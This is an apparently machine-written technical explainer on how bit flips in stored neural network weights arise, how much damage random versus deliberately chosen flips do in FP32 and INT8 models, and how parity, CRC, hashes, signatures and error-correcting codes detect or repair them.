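# Checking Neural Network Weights for Bit Flips: Every Change, or Only Those That Alter Behaviour

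## Stored weights and how their bits change

A trained neural network is stored mostly as a long list of numbers called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one signal inside the network affects the next, and training fixes these values before the network goes into service. Memory holds each weight as a row of bits. Occasionally a bit flip occurs, meaning that a bit changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 without any program writing to it. Some checks test whether the stored bits still match the originals. Others test the network's behaviour and detect only flips that change it.

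Whether a bit flip alters a network's behaviour matters most when stopping the network would interrupt useful work. In 2020 the European Space Agency's Φ-Sat-1 mission used machine learning in orbit to identify cloudy images so that the satellite would not use its radio link to send them. Suppose that a check on a similar satellite finds one changed bit among the many millions that make up its image classifier. The operator has to decide, either then or through a rule written before launch, whether to take the classifier out of service and reload it, losing images in the meantime, or to leave it running on the assumption that one bit makes no difference. That assumption is often correct. *Machine Learning in Space* (Lange, Fontana and colleagues, 2024) reports that most random single-bit flips in cloud-detection networks had a negligible effect on accuracy. But some single flips ruin a network,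 and the effect depends largely on how memory encodes the weight and which of its bits has changed.

### Two ways to store a weight

Training commonly produces weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32). Before putting a network on a small device, engineers often convert its weights to 8-bit integers (INT8), which take a quarter of the memory and let the network run faster. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) made this conversion for the computing payload of Chaohu-1, a radar satellite launched in 2022. In *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing*, they write that onboard deployment typically requires this step.

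An INT8 weight normally uses two's complement, the standard way computers represent negative whole numbers. Counting from the right, bits 0 to 6 are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and bit 7 is worth −128. The weight 12 is therefore 00001100, or 8 + 4. If bit 0 flips, the weight becomes 00001101, or 13. If bit 7 flips instead, it becomes 10001100, which is −128 + 12, or −116.

The network works with a real number computed from the stored integer. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, written for models on phones and other small devices, computes it by subtracting an offset, which is zero for weights, and multiplying by a scale that a group of weights shares. With a scale of 0.01, the weight above stands for 0.12, the first flip turns it into 0.13 and the second into −1.16. A single flip can change an INT8 weight by at most 128 times its scale. The specification also limits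 weights to the range from −127 to 127, so the pattern for −128 should never occur, but only a few flips produce it.

FP32 works more like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign s, eight bits give an exponent e, and the remaining 23 bits, the mantissa, give a fraction f between 0 and 1. For ordinary values the number is

(−1)^s × (1 + f) × 2^(e − 127)

The weight 0.1 is stored as very nearly 1.6 × 2^(−4), so its exponent field holds 123, or 01111011 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to that field, making it 251. The weight becomes 1.6 × 2^124, about 3.4 × 10^37.

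| Stored weight | Bit that flips | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| INT8, 12 | bit 0 | 13 |
| INT8, 12 | bit 3 | 4 |
| INT8, 12 | bit 7 | −116 |
| FP32, 0.1 | lowest mantissa bit | about 0.09999999 |
| FP32, 0.1 | sign bit | −0.1 |
| FP32, 0.1 | lowest exponent bit | 0.05 |
| FP32, 0.1 | top exponent bit | about 3.4 × 10^37 |

The result in the last row applies to most trained weights, not just 0.1. Every FP32 value with a magnitude below 2 has a 0 in its top exponent bit, and most trained weights are well below that, so flipping this bit nearly always increases a weight's magnitude. Flips in lower exponent bits can also do a lot of damage. Lange and colleagues give the example of a weight that changes from 12.38249 to roughly 53 billion when one of its middle exponent bits flips from 0 to 1.

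### What flips a bit

Particle strikes are the best-known cause of bit flips. An energetic particle passing through a chip frees electric charge in the silicon, and if enough of that charge collects in one memory cell, the cell changes state. On the ground, these are mainly alpha particles from the chip's packaging and neutrons produced by cosmic rays (Yan, Shi and colleagues, 2019, *When Single Event Upset Meets Deep Neural Networks*). Cleaner packaging reduces the alpha particles, but shielding does little against neutrons. One strike can flip several neighbouring cells. Here, an "upset" means all the bits flipped by a single strike. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which presents a design for a satellite AI chip, notes that upsets of several bits become more common as transistors shrink.

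Memory can also fail without a particle strike. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) points to ageing components and manufacturing defects. Low supply voltage is another cause, and engineers sometimes lower the voltage deliberately to save power. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) cites measurements on SRAM, the fast memory on the processor chip, in which tolerating one wrong bit in a hundred cut the memory's active power by 71.6% and its idle power by 46.9%.

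The stored file can decay as well. Flash memory keeps its bits as trapped charge, which leaks away over years, and each read slightly disturbs other cells in the same block. According to *FLINT* (2026), a design for running large language models from flash, the controller has to correct and rewrite the data in even the most robust kind of flash after roughly 100,000 to a million reads of a block, or after several years.

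Rowhammer is a disturbance in DRAM, the dense memory that most computers and graphics processors use for bulk data. Accessing one row of cells very frequently drains charge from the row next to it until bits there flip, and an attacker can cause this deliberately. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports eight such flips on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics processor with error correction switched off. A single flip was enough to cut the accuracy of image classifiers by 56% to 80%.

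### Why a changed weight raises no error

A bit flip in an ordinary program has a fair chance of causing a visible failure. If the bit belonged to a memory address or an instruction, the program may jump to the wrong place and crash, and a watchdog timer can then reboot the computer if it hangs. A network's weights, however, are only used as multipliers. Wang and colleagues explain that a network's calculation follows the same path through its layers whatever the weights are, with few of the branching decisions that can misdirect other software, so a wrong weight leads to a wrong result rather than a crash.

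Bit flips are hard to notice partly because of the number formats. In INT8, every pattern of eight bits is a valid number, so a flip that turns 12 into −116 leaves a weight the processor can still use. The arithmetic does not overflow either, because INT8 hardware multiplies small integers and adds the products in wider ones, as *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) describes. A single flipped weight shifts one product of two INT8 numbers by at most 16,384, and the sum commonly has room for values beyond two billion. FP32 reserves some patterns for infinity and "not a number", and a flip can produce them. Flipping the top exponent bit of 1.5, for example, gives "not a number". Even then the processor usually carries on calculating, so the error goes unnoticed unless someone has written a test that looks for such values in the output.

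Some memory hardware includes an error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let it locate and repair a limited number of flips. Many of the cheap commercial parts now used on small satellites lack ECC. Wang and colleagues note that ECC needs support from the processor and the circuit board as well as the memory chip, and that Intel disables it in its desktop processors.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a study of simulated faults in a data-centre graphics processor, describes how the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, classifies the outcomes of a fault. A fault is benign if the program's output stays the same, corrected if a protection such as ECC repairs it, and a detected unrecoverable error if the hardware flags it but cannot repair it. It is silent data corruption if the output is wrong and the hardware gives no sign of it. Without ECC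 or any other check, a flipped weight is nearly always either benign or a cause of silent data corruption, and the user cannot tell which.

A flipped weight also affects every later input until someone reloads the weights, because nothing rewrites them while the network is in use. A running program replaces many other values within a fraction of a second, which erases any flips in them. If the stored file is damaged, reloading from it brings the flip back. Repair therefore needs a golden copy, a protected version of the weights that is known to be good.

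### How many flips to expect

For causes that act steadily over time, such as particle strikes, the expected number of flips is a simple product:

expected flips = number of weights × bits per weight × flip rate per bit × time

The flip rate comes from experiments. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) tested a small network on a reconfigurable chip in a neutron beam and compared copies of the weight memory made before and after irradiation. The copies differed in 492 bits after about 1.18 × 10^11 neutrons had passed through each square centimetre. Dividing the number of changed bits by the number of neutrons per square centimetre gives the memory's cross-section, its effective size as a target. Dividing that by the memory's 262,144 bits gives about 1.6 × 10^(−14) square centimetres per bit. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) quotes the same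 order of magnitude for commercial SRAM, with a scatter of about a factor of ten between manufacturing processes. The flip rate per bit is the cross-section per bit multiplied by the number of particles that cross a square centimetre each second where the chip will work.

The beam test also shows that the count should include only the bits the network uses. The network occupied 10,240 bits, about 4% of the memory. In the beam, a bit flipped somewhere in the memory every 46 seconds on average, but one of the network's bits flipped only about once every 20 minutes.

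Yan and colleagues give a much-simplified example for flips at ground level. They take a rate of 1.33 × 10^(−24) flips per bit per nanosecond, measured for SRAM under natural neutrons, and state that a network with more than 10 million weights has a chance "as high as 10%" of at least one flip in a month. Their rate gives a much higher chance. A 30-day month has about 2.6 × 10^15 nanoseconds, so each bit has a chance of about 3.4 × 10^(−9) of flipping. Ten million FP32 weights have 320 million bits, which gives about 1.1 expected flips a month. If flips are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.1), or about 67%.

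The paper treats the expected number of flips as the probability of at least one flip. This shortcut works only when the expected number is far below one, and here it would give a probability of 110%. The published 10% fits a network of about one million FP32 weights, so the paper may be off by a factor of ten. The corrected expected rate for 10 million FP32 weights is about one flip a month. The same network in INT8 has a quarter of the bits, so its expected rate is 0.28 flips a month, which gives a 24% chance of at least one flip in a month.

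These numbers vary widely with the type of memory and where it is used. Ten million FP32 weights fill 40 megabytes, and Wang and colleagues estimate about 150 flips a day in that much commercial memory in low Earth orbit. If a published rate counts upsets instead of flipped bits, the product must also be multiplied by the average number of flips per upset. The formula does not suit low-voltage memory, where some bits are wrong from the start. If one bit in a hundred were wrong, the INT8 version of the same network would contain 800,000 wrong bits.

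### Critical and harmless flips

A critical flip is a bit flip that changes the network's behaviour beyond a stated tolerance on a stated task. A harmless flip stays within that tolerance. Yan and colleagues supply a way to measure this: test the original network on a fixed set of examples, flip bit i, test again, and take the difference in performance,

ΔP_i = P_original − P_flipped(i)

If the tolerance is one percentage point of accuracy, a flip that lowers accuracy by half a point is harmless and one that lowers it by three points is critical. The label depends on the tolerance and the test images as well as the bit. With a tolerance of a quarter of a point, or a harder set of images, the first flip may also become critical. A harmless flip may still change a few answers, so "harmless" is a looser word than "benign" in the Open Compute Project's sense. The test covers one flip at a time,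 so it does not establish whether two harmless flips are harmless together.

An integrity check tests whether the stored bits have changed. One method compares a checksum, a short value computed from the data, with the checksum computed when the weights were known to be good. Another uses an error-correcting code (ECC). The usual form of ECC, which *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) applies to network weights, corrects one flipped bit in each stored word and detects two. Integrity checks work without information about the network's purpose, so they cannot distinguish critical flips from harmless ones.

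A behavioural monitor tests the network's outputs, its answers to inputs with known right answers, or its activations (the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next). *BARE-AI* (2026), for example, uses monitors built into the AI chip and scores each layer by how far its activations have shifted. Ideally, such a monitor raises no alarm for a harmless flip, so the flip remains in memory.

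Wang and colleagues argue for judging flips by their effect on the task, because many flips leave a network's results unchanged and every correction uses energy and time on a small satellite. If one bit changes in the satellite's memory and the flip is harmless, an integrity check that raises an alarm has still correctly detected the change. "False alarm" is better kept for an alarm raised when no stored bit has changed. A behavioural monitor can raise one when, for example, the satellite passes over terrain unlike any in its training images.

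## Which bit flips change what a network does

The share of bit flips that are critical depends on the number format of the weights, whether the flips are random or chosen, which layer they fall in, and what counts as a change in behaviour. When a network stores its weights in FP32, roughly one random flip in seventy does serious damage. In INT8 networks, a hundred random flips together may lower accuracy by less than one percentage point, although a dozen or so chosen ones can ruin the same network.

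### Floating-point weights

The fullest measurements for FP32 are several years old. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, took 19 image classifiers, flipped one bit at a time and recorded the relative drop in accuracy:

relative drop = (A_original − A_flipped) / A_original

They counted a weight as vulnerable if flipping at least one of its 32 bits cut the network's accuracy by more than 10% of its original value, for example from 90% to below 81%. In eight small networks that recognise handwritten digits, they flipped every bit of every weight. Doing the same for the largest network they studied would have taken about 942 days, so for the five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they sampled 20,000 weights and flipped only the top exponent bit.

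In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. A vulnerable weight usually had only one dangerous bit, so the share of dangerous bits was much smaller. LeNet-5, one of the digit networks, has 61,706 weights, or nearly two million bits, and 28,902 of those bits (about 1.5%) were dangerous. In VGG16, a large photograph classifier, a random flip has at least a 1.3% chance of doing this much damage, according to the paper.

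The dangerous bits were exponent bits, especially the top one. In the five networks for which Hong and colleagues counted directions, every damaging flip went from 0 to 1. A flip from 1 to 0 in the exponent shrinks the weight towards zero, so the weight changes by no more than its own size, which is usually below 1. A flip from 0 to 1 can make it larger by dozens of orders of magnitude. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) reports that flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly picked weight made the FP32 classifier ResNet-18 fail completely. The larger sample in *Terminal Brain Damage* suggests that this is true of slightly fewer than half the weights.

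Flipping any of the other exponent bits does less harm because most trained weights have a magnitude between about 0.00003 and 2. In that range the three bits below the top exponent bit are already 1, so flipping them can only shrink the weight. The four lowest exponent bits may be 0, but changing one of them to 1 still leaves the weight below 2. A weight of 0.1, for example, can grow to at most 1.6. Even an increase of that size can matter where the surrounding numbers are small. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, found that such a flip in the last layer of a compact network could change its predictions by turning a value of about 0.1 into 1.7.

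An enormous weight also has to affect the output to change what the network does. Most of the networks in the 2019 tests use ReLU, a function that replaces negative sums with zero. A negative weight that grows much larger in size tends to produce a huge negative sum, which ReLU erases. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU in a digit network with a variant that lets negative values through, the share of vulnerable weights rose from 50% to 99%. A version of ReLU that caps its output at 6 reduced the share to 1.4%. In some networks, the cap also reduces accuracy. Adding it to AlexNet, a photograph classifier that had already been trained, cut accuracy from 56.5% to 39.8% before any bit had flipped.

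Some of the most sensitive values are the trained scale factors that many networks use in batch normalisation, a step that rescales each layer's activations. In the segmentation network that Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues tested, bit flips in these factors caused more errors than flips in any other kind of value, including ordinary weights. Some of the factors lie between 1 and 2, where flipping the top exponent bit produces "not a number", which spreads through the later layers until the whole output is wrong. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, found that corrupting the stored averages and variances in the same step had almost no effect.

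Language models often use 16-bit formats, which differ in how many bits they give the exponent. Float16 has five exponent bits, so flipping the top one turns 0.1 into about 6,550. Bfloat16 has eight, the same number as FP32, so the flip is equally drastic in both. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) injected faults into running language models and found bfloat16 more vulnerable for this reason. In float16, faults in the top exponent bit reduced one model's accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions to 62.8%, while faults in the other positions left it between 80.5% and 92.9%.

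*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) found the same peak in 32-bit calculations. Faults in the top exponent bit silently corrupted the output of two small language models in 23.4% and 24.2% of cases, about 26 and 96 times the rates for low-order bits. Both studies confirm that the top exponent bit is the dangerous one in newer models too, but they put faults into calculations instead of stored weights, so their percentages do not apply to flips in weight memory.

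### INT8 weights and 32-bit biases

INT8 has no exponent, so no flip can make a weight enormous. When Hong and colleagues converted a LeNet-5 network to INT8 and repeated their test on all 62,600 values, the vulnerable share fell from 49% to zero. But LeNet-5 is tiny, and the test's threshold of a 10% relative drop in accuracy is generous. Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) report in *DeepHammer* that a single flip in an INT8 network's weights causes no observable loss of accuracy 99% of the time.

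Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues show in more detail where INT8 networks are weak. Their network has about 31 million trained values and labels every pixel of a road scene as road, vegetation, sky and so on. They injected 155,000 single flips into the FP32 version, spread evenly over its layers, then repeated the experiment on an INT8 version. They counted the pixels in ten test images whose predicted class changed.

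Flips in the INT8 weights made little difference except in the first layer. Most of the damage came from flips in biases, the trained constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. The usual conversion to INT8 stores weights in 8 bits but keeps biases as 32-bit integers, because accuracy is more sensitive to them and because the layer adds them directly to a 32-bit sum. A flip in bit 30 of a bias shifts that sum by 2^30, whatever the input. This is 65,536 times the most that a flipped INT8 weight can shift one product.

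In the layers that matter most, the largest positive biases are around 2^17, so the bits above that normally just repeat the sign. On average, flips above bit 16 of a bias caused significant errors, flips below bit 13 caused very few, and flips below bit 9 caused none. Once a flip changes the bias enough to outweigh the rest of the sum, flipping a higher bit instead does no further harm.

Biases take up little memory, which partly offsets their sensitivity. A typical filter covering a 3 × 3 patch across 32 channels has 288 weights, which occupy 2,304 bits, and one bias, which occupies 32 bits. A random flip in the filter therefore hits the bias about 1.4% of the time.

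The effect of a flip also depends on which layer it is in. This network has connections that carry early results directly to late layers, so an error in the first few layers reaches the output by several routes. Its deepest layers hardly contribute to the result, and in the INT8 version, flipping the top bit of one of their biases changed no pixels. Rakin and colleagues found a similar contrast in an INT8 version of VGG16 that sorts small images into ten classes. Twenty chosen flips in the first layer cut its accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing, while twenty in the last layer left it at 85%. Yao and colleagues, however, found damaging flips concentrated in both the first and the last few layers. The pattern varies between designs, so a sensitivity ranking used to place protection has to come from the network being protected.

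Removing redundant weights raises the share of bit flips that are critical. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues pruned their network to about 1% of its original size with almost no loss of quality, but each flip did more harm to the smaller network because fewer of its remaining weights were irrelevant. In the same kind of memory, though, the smaller network would receive only about a hundredth as many flips, so critical flips would become more frequent overall only if pruning raised their share more than a hundredfold.

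With some newer compression methods, one flipped bit can change many weights, so the number of changed bits is a poor measure of the number of changed weights. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) compared several methods on one block of weights from Llama-3-8B, a language model. A selected flip changed one weight in the uncompressed version and 70 with AWQ, a common compression method. Other methods store short numbers called seeds and regenerate the weights from them. One flip changed eight weights with one such method, SeedLM, but 7.3 million and 16.8 million with two others. The larger figure is nearly the whole block, and both come from simulating how the error would spread through later weights.

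### Random flips and chosen flips

Radiation flips bits regardless of their importance, whereas an attacker may be able to choose which ones to flip. Rakin et al. and Yao et al. compared the two cases in INT8 image classifiers. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2026) made a similar comparison for sign bits.

| Source | Random flips | Chosen flips |
|---|---|---|
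| Rakin and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 100 flips cost less than 1 percentage point | 13 flips cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% |
| Yao and colleagues, ResNet-20 | 100 flips cost less than 1 percentage point | 21 flips cut accuracy from 90.7% to 10.9% |
| Galil and colleagues, image classifiers | Up to 100,000 sign flips caused no consistent loss in many of 48 networks | 2 sign flips cut ResNet-50's accuracy by 99.8% |

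ResNet-18 stores about 93 million bits in its INT8 form. (Its starting accuracy in this form was 69.5%, compared with 69.8% before conversion.) A hundred random flips have about one chance in 72,000 of hitting even one of the 13 chosen bits. Other damaging combinations exist, and Yao and colleagues list three for a single network, with 13, 18 and 20 flips. But each includes so few of the network's bits that an experiment with random flips will almost never hit one of these combinations. Across 12 pairs of networks and datasets, between 2 and 24 chosen flips reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing.

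Both kinds of result are valid, but they are useful for different purposes. An operator worried about radiation can use the figures for random flips to estimate how often a flip will matter, but those figures cannot be used this way for tampering, because an attacker does not choose bits at random.

Even random flips soon become dangerous in FP32 networks. If each flip has an independent 1.3% chance of causing a relative accuracy drop above 10%, about 52 flips give a 50% chance of at least one such drop. Hong and colleagues also simulated Rowhammer attacks with no control over where the flips landed, running 25 trials on each of 12 memory module profiles. On average, 15.6 of the 25 trials produced an accuracy drop above 10% in VGG16, while the program crashed in only 6 of the 300 trials.

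The result for ResNet-50 seems to conflict with *Terminal Brain Damage*, which concluded that a sign flip changes a typical weight too little to cause severe damage. But Hong and colleagues tested sign bits only in their small digit networks and only one flip at a time, while Galil and colleagues chose pairs of bits to flip in much larger networks. Galil and colleagues also found that sign flips usually did the most damage in image networks, while exponent flips could be even more destructive than sign flips in language models. Still, two sign flips reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a language model with 30 billion weights, from 78% to zero.

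Random flips can occasionally ruin a language model too. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped bits at random in the INT8 weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, at a rate of three per 10,000 bits. The affected layers hold about 85 million 8-bit weights, so each trial flipped roughly 200,000 bits. The study measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, and counted a value above 100 as a catastrophic failure. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most of the 500 trials, but it exceeded 100 in 26 of them (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst.

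Follow-up tests showed that a single flipped bit could reproduce some of these failures. If one bit were responsible in every failed trial, about one random flip in four million would be catastrophic for this model. The true rate may be lower, because some failures may need several flips together. An average over all 500 trials would hide the difference between the many that went well and the few that failed. This difference matters when flips build up slowly between reloads, because an operator has only one copy of the network, and it could be one that fails.

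### How the measure of behaviour changes the count

After a bit flip, a language model may still pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question but explain it in different words or with different facts. Whether the flip is critical then depends on whether the tolerance applies to the answer or to the explanation.

In *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic*, Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026) ran OpenBioLLM, a medical language model with 8 billion weights, on 60 questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam and kept the 43 that it answered correctly. They then flipped bits in an accumulator, the 32-bit register in which the processor adds up products of INT8 numbers, rather than in stored weights. For each of the 43 questions, they tried two single-bit flips in each of four groups of bits, making 86 trials per group.

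| Bits flipped in the accumulator | Answer became wrong | Generated text changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 to 15 | 0% | 0% |
| 16 to 23 | 0% | 0% |
| 24 to 31 | 5.8% | 84.9% |

In the highest group, 5 of the 86 faults made the answer wrong and 73 changed the text, so the share of critical faults is 5.8% if only the answer counts and 84.9% if any change to the text counts. Napolean and colleagues suggest that the answer often survives because the model gives its letter early, before the error has affected many words. A single different word counts as a change to the text even if the meaning is the same, so the test does not establish that 85% of the explanations became medically worse.

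The sample is also small. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.8% is 2.5% to 12.9%, and the groups with no wrong answers are compatible with a true rate of up to 4.3%. The percentages also cannot be used to estimate the effects of flips in stored weights, because an accumulator fault disturbs one sum once, while a flipped weight is wrong in every later calculation that uses it. The gap between the two measures is still relevant to stored weights, since an error of any origin can change a model's longer text without changing its short answer.

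Similarity scores are a third measure, between exact text and a final answer. They compare two texts and give a value near 1 when the texts are much alike. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) flipped single bits in the memory where Qwen3-8B, another language model, keeps intermediate results for text it has already read, so these faults, too, were outside the stored weights. Flips could make the output diverge from the fault-free text while a score based on meaning stayed at 0.93 or above and one based on shared wording stayed at 0.71 or above. Only flips in the top exponent bit pushed the scores lower. An operator who accepted any meaning score above 0.9 would have treated flips in every other position as harmless.

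### Rare classes and rare inputs

For image classifiers, the usual measure is average accuracy, which can hide the complete loss of a rare class. Suppose a satellite's network is used to detect wildfires, and one image in a thousand contains one. A flip that makes the network miss every fire lowers its accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, so a check that allows a one-point drop would count that flip as harmless.

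The last layer of the INT8 segmentation network has one bias for each of six classes. A flip in any of bits 17 to 30 raises a positive bias so much that the network assigns every pixel to that class, or lowers a negative bias so much that the network never predicts that class. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues could therefore calculate the damage from the share of pixels that each class normally receives.

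| Original bias | Share of pixels before the flip | Prediction after the flip | Pixels that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −25,983 | 0% | never this class | 0% |
| 2,355 | 45.09% | always this class | 54.91% |
| −187 | 4.28% | never this class | 4.28% |
| 300 | 27.58% | always this class | 72.42% |
| −1,494 | 6.91% | never this class | 6.91% |
| 923 | 16.14% | always this class | 83.86% |

The average of the last column is 37.06%, close to the measured 37.64%. In the third row, the network loses an entire class, but only 4.28% of the pixels change, so a tolerance of 5% would let the flip pass as harmless. Setting a separate tolerance for each class would catch the flip.

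Deliberate flips can have even narrower effects. Hong and colleagues found single flips that made a network misclassify one image while lowering its overall accuracy by less than 5% in relative terms. About 8,000 of the 2.5 million weights in a version of AlexNet had a bit that could do this for one pair of classes. *DeepNcode* (2024) describes attacks that make a network classify images of one class as another while aiming to leave the remaining classes unaffected.

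Separate tolerances help only if the test set contains the inputs that go wrong. Suppose a flip changes the answer for one image in 10,000. A random test set of 1,000 images has about a 90% chance of containing no affected images (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905), but a satellite that classifies 10,000 images a day would make about one such error daily. A behavioural monitor that uses a fixed set of test inputs can miss the flip for the same reason.

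## Checks on the stored bits

A flip that affects one image in 10,000 still changes a stored bit, so a check that reads the weights can detect it without being given one of those images. Integrity checks all compare the weights in memory with a reference value saved while the weights were correct. They differ in which changes they miss, how much memory the reference takes, and whether the reference is enough to repair the weights.

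### From parity to a full copy

The main methods, roughly from the simplest to the strongest, are:

| Method | Reference value and its usual place | Changes that escape | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 bit beside each word | Any even number of flips in a word | Nothing |
| Additive checksum | 8 to 32 bits per block, beside the block or in a separate table | Changes that cancel in the sum | Nothing |
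| Cyclic redundancy check (CRC) | Often 16 or 32 bits per block, in the same places | A tiny share of larger changes | Usually nothing |
| Cryptographic hash | Often 256 bits per file, in a separate list | In practice, only changes by someone who also replaces the hash | Nothing |
| Keyed code | Often 256 bits per file, with a secret key kept elsewhere | In practice, only changes by someone who has the key | Nothing |
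| SECDED | 8 bits beside each 64-bit word | Some patterns of three or more flips | One flip per word |
| Golden copy | The whole model, in protected memory or storage | Identical flips in both copies | Every changed weight |

A parity bit is 0 if a group of bits contains an even number of 1s, and 1 if it contains an odd number. The INT8 weight 12, or 00001100, has two 1s, so its parity bit is 0. Any single flip makes the count odd, but a second flip in the same weight makes it even again.

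An additive checksum treats the weights in a block as whole numbers, adds them up and keeps the lowest bits of the total. If an 8-bit checksum covers a block of INT8 weights and one random bit flips in each of two weights, the changes cancel when both flips hit the same bit position in opposite directions. Two flips of the top bit always cancel, because each shifts the total by 128 and an 8-bit sum ignores multiples of 256. If 0s and 1s are equally common, the checksum misses about 7% of these double flips.

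A CRC is much better at detecting small changes. It treats the stored bits as the coefficients of a polynomial D(x) and divides by a fixed polynomial G(x) of degree m, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. The remainder is the m-bit reference value:

R(x) = x^m · D(x) mod G(x)

A change goes undetected only if the pattern of flipped bits, written as a polynomial in the same way, is a multiple of G(x). With a well-chosen G(x), the check detects every single flip and any run of damage spanning m bits or fewer. It also detects every pair of flips if the block is short enough. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) calculate in *RADAR* that 13 check bits are enough to detect any one or two flips in a group of 512 INT8 weights.

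For changes with no special structure, the size of the reference value sets the odds. An ideal m-bit check turns altered data into any of 2^m values with equal probability, and one of those is the stored value, so

chance of a miss ≈ 2^(−m)

An 8-bit check misses one such change in 256, and a 32-bit check misses one in 4.3 billion. The additive checksum's 7% miss rate is about 18 times the ideal rate for 8 bits.

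A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 comes close to the ideal with m = 256. There is little reason to use one for errors caused by radiation, since a 32-bit CRC misses almost none of them and takes less computation. The hash is better at detecting deliberate changes, because nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash.

None of the methods described so far can repair a weight. If each layer or block has its own reference value, they can identify which one is damaged, so the operator can reload that part instead of the whole model.

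### Accidents and deliberate changes

A checksum can reveal radiation damage because the stored value no longer matches the weights. But a person who can change both can recompute the checksum for the new weights, since the calculation needs no secret key. A longer reference value does not prevent this. A 256-bit hash stored next to the model protects against accidents and against someone who can change only the weights, but not against someone who can also replace the hash.

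One remedy is to store the reference value in memory that the attacker cannot write to. Another is to use a keyed code, such as HMAC-SHA-256, which mixes a secret key into the hash so that nobody without the key can compute a matching value. The key then needs protection instead of the reference value.

Error-correcting codes have the same weakness. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, point out that an adversary could alter the weights, recompute the check bits and store those too. Their chip design hides the check bits inside the weights and combines each check bit with one bit of a secret stream. They acknowledge that someone who observes enough of the stream could predict the output of their simple generator, and suggest a lightweight cipher as a stronger but larger replacement. Hardware ECC has a related limit even without an attacker. The memory controller computes new check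 bits at every normal write, so if faulty software overwrites a weight, ECC treats the wrong value as correct.

With a digital signature, the device that runs the model does not need to store a secret. The publisher signs a hash of the model with a private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing model files in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. A valid signature shows that the files are the ones the publisher signed, but it does not protect against flips that occur after loading.

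### Error correction and its cost

SECDED can repair a flip because its check bits overlap in a way that identifies the position. A small version protects four data bits. Number seven positions from 1 to 7, and put check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 and the data in the other four. The check bits make the number of 1s even in three overlapping sets:

- check bit 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check bit 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
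- check bit 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

If position 6 flips, the counts for check bits 2 and 4 become odd while the count for check bit 1 stays even. The numbers of the failed checks add up to the position to repair, 2 + 4 = 6. An eighth bit stores the parity of the other seven. One flip makes the parity of all eight bits odd. After two flips it is still even but at least one of the three checks fails, so the decoder reports an error it cannot repair.

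Three flips make the overall parity odd again, so the decoder may treat them as a single flip and change a bit that was correct. Rahaman and colleagues measured this in a stronger code that corrects two flips per block. In tests of 10,000 random blocks for each number of flips, their decoder repaired every block with one or two flips, but with three it wrote wrong weights in 47% of cases. If the hardware uses the same check bits only to raise an alarm, it detects every pattern of one to four flips. Automatic repair therefore reduces the number of flips the code can reliably detect.

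The usual SECDED arrangement adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, or 12.5%. Rahaman and colleagues modelled the storage overhead of conventional ECC using 14 check bits for every 16 INT8 weights (128 bits), or 10.94%. This is enough to correct two flips per block rather than one because the block is longer. For Llama-3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, the check bits take 878 MB.

The processor also has to fetch the check bits. Rahaman and colleagues report 9.86% extra traffic, but that is the check bits' share of the protected total (0.875/8.875). Relative to unprotected traffic, the increase is 10.94%, the same as for storage. They estimate that fetching the check bits uses 141 millijoules per inference for the 8-billion-weight model, assuming that the processor fetches each weight once. The estimate uses published energy figures for memory access, not measurements of a running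 system.

ECC's overhead on graphics processors depends on the card and the workload. In the GPUHammer study, Lin and colleagues report that switching ECC on slows machine-learning inference on the NVIDIA A6000 by up to 10% and reduces the card's memory capacity by 6.25%. *SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier figures of 10% to 20% more memory and a 2% to 3% loss of speed. An operator should therefore measure the slowdown on the actual model, particularly if fetching weights already takes most of the running time.

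### RADAR

ECC protects every bit of a weight equally. RADAR has lower overhead because it concentrates on the top bit. Li and colleagues examined 100 simulated attacks on each of two INT8 image classifiers, with ten chosen flips per attack. All 1,000 flips in ResNet-20 and 913 of the 1,000 in ResNet-18 hit the top bit of a weight.

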